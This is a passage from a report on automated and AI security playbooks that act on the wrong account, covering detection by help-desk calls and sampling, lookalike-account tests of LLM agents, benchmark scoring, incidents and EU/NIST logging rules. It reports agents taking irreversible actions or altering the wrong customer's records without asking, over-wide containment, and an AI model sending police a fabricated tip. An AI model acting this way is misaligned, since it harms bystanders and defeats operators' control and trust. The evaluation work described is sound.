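Steven Morgan will probably call the help desk, and his call shows who lost access even when the alert contains the wrong account. To trace the error, the help desk has to record his object ID, check whether a security action caused the lockout and tell the SOC. If it treats the call as a forgotten password, it may restore his access and close the only ticket that points to the error.

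People affected by a wrong-target action often don't know what happened. According to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*, Windows users receive a notification when Defender isolates their device, but Mac and Linux users do not, so a Mac user may report the isolation as a broken network connection. Service accounts can't report a problem, and an employee on leave may not notice one for two weeks.

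The hospital figures suggest how many errors a team might miss if it relied on people to report them. Based on voluntary reports, the estimate had been about nine wrong-patient orders a year at an average hospital, according to Columbia University. The retract-and-reorder estimate is about 1,300 a year for each of the four hospitals. The gap might be smaller in security because a locked-out employee has a reason to call, whereas clinicians had usually corrected the order before it affected anyone.

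*Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* includes help-desk tickets among an agent's sources but notes that they usually arrive after the machine logs. In one of its tasks, an agent loses points for citing tickets as evidence, because a user's complaint means that the attack has already succeeded. A late complaint is still useful for finding wrong-target actions, since it may be the only sign of an error in the alert.

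### Random samples

All the methods so far start from a clue. A random sample can also find errors that left none, provided that the reviewer investigates each case from the original evidence. If a share p of actions hit the wrong target, the chance that a random sample of n actions contains at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose that 0.2% of actions hit the wrong target, or one in 500.

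| Actions reviewed | Chance of finding at least one wrong-target action |
|---|---|
| 50 | 9.5% |
| 200 | 33.0% |
| 500 | 63.2% |
| 1,000 | 86.5% |
| 1,500 | 95.0% |

A review of 200 actions would miss the problem two times out of three. A review of 1,500 would take 250 hours at ten minutes an action. These figures hold only if the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. A reviewer who recognises only half of them needs to review about 3,000 actions for the same 95% chance of finding the problem.

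The 0.2% is an assumption, because nobody appears to have published a rate for security actions. It equals 200 per 100,000, near the top of the 142 to 202 range that Garrod and colleagues give for wrong-patient orders in emergency departments. Most of the other studies they reviewed found rates of about 32 to 61 per 100,000.

If a random sample of 200 actions contains no wrong-target actions, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a company that takes 1,000 actions a day would hit the wrong target 15 times a day.

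A team can find errors faster by concentrating on risky actions, such as those where the lookup returned more than one candidate. Suppose these make up 5% of all actions but contain 80% of the wrong-target ones. The error rate among them is then:

0.2% × 0.80 / 0.05 = 3.2%

At that rate, a sample of 93 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The team still needs a smaller random sample of the other actions, because it could be wrong about which actions are risky. It also can't use the 3.2% as an estimate for all actions.

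### Testing with lookalike accounts

A company can look for these faults before deployment by creating pairs of test accounts that are easy to confuse. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, did this with tau-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents handle shop customers' requests. One of its lookup tools returns the first customer whose name and zip code match. The fault had never shown up in the benchmark's tests because no two of its customers had the same name and zip code.

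The researchers added a second customer with the same name and zip code to 87 tasks and tested 13 agents on them. They counted a wrong-account write when an agent changed the second customer's records or used that customer's payment method. In the runs below, the simulated user knew the street address on the account and would give it if asked. Each row for the first-match lookup covers 1,131 conversations, and the next two rows average over both positions of the second customer.

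| What the lookup did | Wrong-account writes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Returned the first match, with the second customer listed first | 25.8% | 11.8% |
| Returned the first match, with the requester listed first | 0% | 65.0% |
| Returned every match | 4.2% | 54.9% |
| Returned every match, with part of the street hidden | 0.9% | 64.5% |
| Returned an account only after the user's street matched | 0% | 66.5% |

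The first two rows come from the same faulty tool, which takes the first result. A tester who had always listed the right customer first would have found no errors. The playbook in the Morgan example has the same fault, so it would pass a test in which Stephen came first in the directory.

The task completion rate with the street check was 66.0%, the same as the agents' rate when only one customer matched. Its error rate was zero by design, provided the user knows the street and gives it truthfully. A security playbook could use a similar lookup that requires the object ID from the alert and returns an account only if the ID matches.

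More capable models do not solve the problem if the lookup hides the second match. In another test, Zhao and colleagues asked agents to take an irreversible action, such as cancelling "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva". They varied what the search returned and counted how often the agents acted without asking. The newer models tested were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents acted | Three newer models acted |
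|---|---|---|
| The only match | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two matches, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two matches, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

When the search gave a count, the newer models always looked up the second reservation and never cancelled either reservation. Without a count, nothing prompted them to look. Two of the newest models also ran 40 of the shop tasks and changed the wrong account in about one conversation in five when the lookup returned the other customer first.

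These were customer-service tasks, so the rates don't predict how often a security agent would disable the wrong account, but a company could use the same method. It could create two harmless accounts named Stephen and Steven Morgan, two test laptops whose names differ by swapped digits, and a new account that reuses a former employee's username. It would then raise a test alert about one of each pair, vary which one the directory returns first, and check both afterwards. A run passes if the playbook disables or isolates the right target and leaves the lookalike unchanged. If the alert has too little information to tell the two apart, the playbook passes only if it stops.

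Sixty runs without an error would rule out only an error rate above about 5% on such cases, so passing the test doesn't prove that the system has no faults. The team should repeat the test whenever the model, prompt, tools or lookup rules change.

### Scoring the target separately

A test can also hide wrong-target errors in an overall score. Under the baseline methods in Suresh Babu and Indukuri's study, which had no check on the target, agents never chose the wrong tool but acted on the wrong target in 24 to 26% of runs. SOC-bench, the benchmark that *Design Principles* proposed in March 2026, avoids part of this problem by scoring the action and its targets separately. In its containment task, which it models on the 2021 Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack, an agent recommends what to do at 30-minute intervals. Each recommendation receives three scores:

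| Part of the recommendation | Fully correct | Partly correct | Wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment actions | 20 | 10 | −20 |
| Action targets | 40 | 20 | −20 |
| Reasoning and evidence | 40 | 20 | −20 |

On this scale, the recommendation to disable an account in the Morgan case would earn 20 points, and the wrong target would lose 20. A well-supported explanation of the attack on Stephen's account could still earn 40, bringing the total to 40 out of 100. An agent that was partly right about the target and the reasoning but proposed no correct action would also have 40 points before its 20-point penalty. A team should therefore report the target score separately instead of relying on the total.

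The scale also gives partial credit to agents that act too widely. A list with some correct targets and some irrelevant ones counts as partly correct, so disabling both Morgans could earn 20 points for targets. *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026), a blog post about the OpenSec benchmark, explains that OpenSec subtracts points for each wrong containment because an agent could otherwise score well by isolating every computer, including the right one.

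SOC-bench is still a conceptual design with no published model results. Its designers acknowledge that several containment actions may be valid at once, which makes a single correct answer hard to define. A lookalike test avoids much of that difficulty because the tester decides in advance which account the attacker controls.

### Documented incidents

Public reports of automated security responses that went wrong mostly describe misjudged threats. The clearest public examples of actions taken on the wrong target involve people using administrative tools.

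| Incident | Who or what acted | Threat judgement | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Defender deletes shortcuts, January 2023 | Software | Wrong | The files that the software had flagged |
| Cloudflare disables its own storage service, February 2025 | An employee | No sign that it was wrong | Wrong |
| Cloudflare updates the wrong system, March 2025 | Employees | None involved | Wrong |
| Microsoft Entra lockouts, April 2025 | Software | Wrong | The accounts that the software had flagged |

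The Entra lockouts are the best-known case with user accounts. According to Cybersecurity News, Microsoft had mistakenly logged some users' refresh tokens and then cancelled those tokens as a precaution. Between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on 20 April, the cancellation set off false alerts that the users' passwords might have leaked. That doesn't explain the lockout an administrator described in Office 365 for IT Pros, which he traced to 05:01 UTC on 19 April, a day earlier. TechRadar also reports that Microsoft gave users different explanations. None of these reports suggests that the software confused one user with another, so comparing the alert's ID with the target's would have found no mismatch.

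The Defender case was also a false positive. A faulty update led the software to delete shortcuts it had mistaken for malware, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Defender “obliterating” users with false password alerts*.

The February incident at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, is closer to the Morgan case. Cloudflare (2025) explains that an employee was responding to a report of a phishing site hosted on R2, its file storage service. Instead of disabling the site's storage, the employee disabled the gateway that serves all of R2. Every R2 operation failed for 59 minutes. Engineers found the cause 30 minutes after the action by reviewing the service's deployment history, but they couldn't reverse the action with the normal tool because that tool depended on R2. Cloudflare noticed quickly because a major service had stopped, but one locked-out employee would not set off that kind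 of alarm.

In March 2025, Cloudflare engineers replaced the credentials that R2 uses to reach its storage (Jones, 2025, *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025*). They left out a setting that named the production system, so the command installed the new credentials on another system. They believed the update had worked and deleted the old credentials. R2 began to fail about an hour later. During the outage, they created another set of credentials and sent it to the same wrong system before they found the mistake in the release history.

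Cloudflare now logs the last characters of the credential ID that R2 is using, and engineers must check that these characters match the new ID before deleting the old credentials. The same comparison would have distinguished 7c41 from 9e02.

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of security automation disabling one person's account instead of another's. The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that such errors are rare, because a company that finds one may fix it as an ordinary help-desk problem and has little reason to publish it. A company whose logs record the action as successful may never find the error.

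## What laws and standards require, and how long to keep records

A company can find a mistake like the Morgan one only if it logged the right fields and still has the log when someone looks. Security standards and the EU's AI law require logs in some situations, but a log can meet those requirements without containing the model's recommendation or the account in the alert.

### The US baseline for audit records

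The usual starting point is control AU-3 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). US federal agencies must use the catalogue as their baseline, and the U.S. Department of Education's *Audit and Accountability Standards* (2025) also bind the department's contractors and outside service providers.

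AU-3 requires an audit record to establish six things. This entry for the Morgan case would meet all of them:

| What AU-3 requires | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type of event | Disable account |
| When it occurred | 10:14:33 UTC |
| Where it occurred | Entra ID, example.com |
| Source | svc-playbook |
| Outcome | Success |
| Identity of any people, subjects or objects associated with it | svc-playbook, 9e02 |

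The original line, `disable user: success`, would fail because it gives only the event type and outcome. The fuller entry passes, but it still doesn't show that the playbook disabled the wrong account.

An auditor could read two of the items more strictly. NIST says an outcome can include the system's security state after the event, which would cover a verified outcome, but it also accepts a simple indication of success or failure. "Any" associated identity could include Stephen's account, 7c41, but AU-3 doesn't require the record to show which account the alert concerned. None of the six items clearly covers the model's recommendation.

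A company can close these gaps through AU-3(1), an optional addition in which it lists its own extra fields. It could require the permanent ID in the alert, the recommendation as the model wrote it, every candidate the lookup returned, and the target's state as read back. An auditor could then check for those fields. NIST cautions that unneeded information can mislead reviewers and increase privacy risks.

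### NIST's unfinished work on agents

NIST is adapting SP 800-53 to AI through overlays, which are sets of controls tailored to one kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes separate overlays for single agents and groups of agents, but the only discussion draft it lists, from January 2026, is for predictive AI. The title follows a September 2026 executive order that requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

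A separate NIST project covers agent identity. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) suggest three use cases, including agents that take or recommend security actions. They want logs to link each action to the agent's identity and show the action's outcome. They also want to track where an agent's prompts and input data came from, which could help a reviewer trace "S. Morgan" back to the alert. Among other questions, they ask readers how to make an agent's log tamper-proof.

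The paper drew more than 600 responses, and on 27 October NIST published ten design principles. One is a tamper-evident trail that the agent cannot alter, and NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet all ten, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026). A practice guide with worked examples is still to come. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) also include traceable identity and auditability among ten principles for managing agents, in a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

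This work mainly concerns the acting identity. For example, NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that an agent using an employee's credentials can impersonate that employee, which makes it hard to prove who acted. Fixing this would show that svc-playbook disabled the account, but not that it disabled the wrong one.

In October, NIST and two other US agencies also published voluntary practices for incidents caused by AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies or controls. The Morgan mistake probably falls outside this definition, because the policy let the playbook disable any account and its lookup rule was to take the first result. A company that investigated only control incidents could therefore miss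 wrong-target actions.

### Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk. Zhao quotes Article 12 as requiring these systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The Act lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, so it doesn't specify whether other systems must log the recommendation or the target's ID.

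In the 2024 text, Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, to keep the automatically generated logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, which uses the system. The minimum is six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. A company should check the amended text before it sets deletion dates.

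If these duties applied in the Morgan case, the model's vendor would keep the logs it controls, and the employer would keep the playbook's logs. Because the duties apply to logs that the AI system generates, they may not cover the directory's log or the SIEM's alerts. An auditor would also need those records, so the employer should set a retention period for them too.

The duties do not apply yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It postponed the original date of 2 August 2026, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new ones:

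| Kind of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Annex III systems already in use before 2 December 2027 stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). Systems that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030. A security team that later lets an advisory tool disable accounts by itself would have to consider whether that is a significant change.

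### Whether a security response tool is high-risk

Vendors often sell logging products as a way to comply with Article 12. But that article applies only to high-risk systems, and most security response tools probably don't qualify as high-risk.

Critical infrastructure is the most obvious high-risk category for security tools under the EU AI Act, but it covers only "safety components", which directly protect people or the physical integrity of the infrastructure. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, part of the Act's explanatory text, components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes should not qualify as safety components". McCann FitzGerald reports that the Commission's draft guidelines also limit the category to systems used by organisations that the authorities have designated as critical entities.

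The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* applies the exclusion to a tool that monitors an electricity grid's communication networks for cyber threats. That tool only alerts staff and runs separately from the systems that control the physical grid. An agent that could isolate a computer controlling a substation would differ on both points, and the Commission's examples don't settle whether the exclusion would cover it. Its vendor could still argue that its purpose is solely cybersecurity, since the recital refers to the component's purpose and not to what it might disrupt.

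They also show how narrow the distinctions can be. A system that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdowns, but a similar system that passes anomalies to a human operator to check is listed among the examples that are not high-risk.

A security tool could also be high-risk under the employment heading. This category includes systems for monitoring or evaluating people at work, according to the Act's text as reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 57*. Disabling an account to stop an attacker doesn't seem to fit. A tool that scores employees' behaviour to find disloyal insiders is closer, particularly if managers use the scores in disciplinary decisions. The Act has exceptions for Annex III systems with a minor role, but Cuatrecasas notes that these don't cover systems that profile people.

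Third, the tool may form part of a regulated product. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes a Commission document that applies the high-risk rules to AI security functions in wireless devices. Recital 55 concerns critical infrastructure, so it would not necessarily help the maker of such a device. A playbook that disables accounts in a company's directory is not part of a wireless device.

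An ordinary company's account-disabling playbook is therefore probably not high-risk, and Article 12 alone is not a good reason for its owner to buy a logging product. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not final, and they acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

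### Standards for AI logs

Two technical standards, both drafts in 2025, are meant to supply some of the missing detail. ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging by AI systems, and the European standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Zhao, working from documents current in September 2026, still describes the guidance on logging as in preparation.

A buyer should ask any vendor that advertises conformity which version of the standard it followed and whether that version is final. Under the AI Act, following a European standard creates a presumption of compliance only once the Commission has listed the standard in the EU's Official Journal. An ISO number alone doesn't create that presumption. Even if a system complies, its logs may not be enough to settle a particular claim about it.

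### How long an investigation might need

SP 800-53 leaves the retention period to each organisation, so a company must estimate how late it might discover a mistake. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, describes some recent delays. An Anthropic model sent police a fabricated tip that went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia of a breach after 84 days, and Google took about four months to confirm one.

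The table shows how much time would remain before deletion if an investigation began only then. Six months is taken as 182 days and four months as 120 days.

| Delay | Logs kept 90 days | Logs kept six months | Logs kept a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 days | 18 days left | 110 days left | 293 days left |
| 84 days | 6 days left | 98 days left | 281 days left |
| About four months | Already deleted | About 62 days left | About 245 days left |

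These incidents happened while AI companies were training or testing agents, and the delays measure different things (detection, notification and confirmation), so they don't predict how long a wrong-target action would go unnoticed. But they suggest that keeping records for only 90 days is risky, especially for errors that nobody complains about.

### Personal data in the record

Keeping records for longer also means keeping more personal data. The evidence in the Morgan case includes Stephen's sign-ins and mailbox rules, and other cases might include whole emails. The candidate list names Steven, who had nothing to do with the attack. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need for a purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. NIST warns that audit trails can expose personal information, especially when they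 record inputs. Its optional control AU-3(3) limits such information to elements the organisation has identified in a privacy risk assessment.

Steven faces a further problem. Anyone who later searches for 9e02 will find that the security team disabled his account during an attack. An AI agent that reads old cases, as one of Elastic's does, might treat this as a reason to suspect him. Deleting the entry would destroy the evidence of the mistake, so the company should add a correction that appears whenever someone retrieves the original:

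```
e7  CORRECTION           parent: e5
    account:             ...9e02
    finding:             disabled in error; no sign of compromise
    access restored:     10:55 UTC
```

Different parts of the record can have different lifetimes. The periods below are examples that a company could adapt, not legal requirements.

| Part of the record | Keep for | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Times, action, account IDs, policy version, result of the ID comparison, verified outcome, corrections | 2 years | Security team and auditors |
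| Model output, prompt, tool definition, candidates' names and departments | 1 year | Named investigators |
| Retrieved emails, sign-in logs and mailbox rules | 6 months | Named investigators, who must give a reason each time |

After six months, nobody could rerun the model on the original evidence, but a reviewer could still see that the model wrote "S. Morgan". The company should suspend deletion for any case with an open complaint or investigation.

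NIST's controls also keep staff who administer access controls from administering the audit function, and let an organisation specify who can read, append to or delete audit records. A playbook needs only permission to append. Managers don't need to browse the evidence, which might reveal private matters unrelated to the attack.

### Erasing content without breaking the chain

Deleting part of a hash-chained log normally looks like tampering. Kodathala's gateway avoids this by encrypting the sensitive content and later clearing it, while leaving the log's rows in place. The gateway protects all of its content with one master key, so destroying that key would make everyone's content unreadable. To erase content by destroying keys, a company needs a separate key for each part it may have to erase.

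Suppose m is the sensitive content of entry n and k is its key. The software encrypts the content and puts a hash of the encrypted version, c, in the chain:

c = Encrypt(k, m)

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, n, other fields, H(c))

Once the company destroys every copy of the key k, nobody can read the encrypted record c. The company can also delete c, because an auditor needs only the stored hash H(c) to check the chain. Encrypting with a random key prevents anyone from guessing the contents of the original record m and testing the guess against the stored hash, which a plain hash, H(m), would allow.

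The Morgan record needs at least two keys because it concerns two people. If one key protected everything, erasing Steven's details would also erase the evidence about the attack on Stephen. The account ID 9e02 is also personal data, even without a name, as long as the directory can link it to Steven. The company could move both account IDs into the encrypted parts and leave only "same account: NO" in the readable part. After erasure, the log would still show that the playbook had acted on a different account from the one in the alert, without identifying either man.

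Even after a key is destroyed, a forgotten backup of it makes the content readable again. An engineer could also destroy a key to hide a mistake, so the company should require two people to approve each deletion and should log who approved it and why. It should also ask its data protection adviser whether destroying a key satisfies an erasure request, since Kodathala describes a technical design and not a legal ruling.
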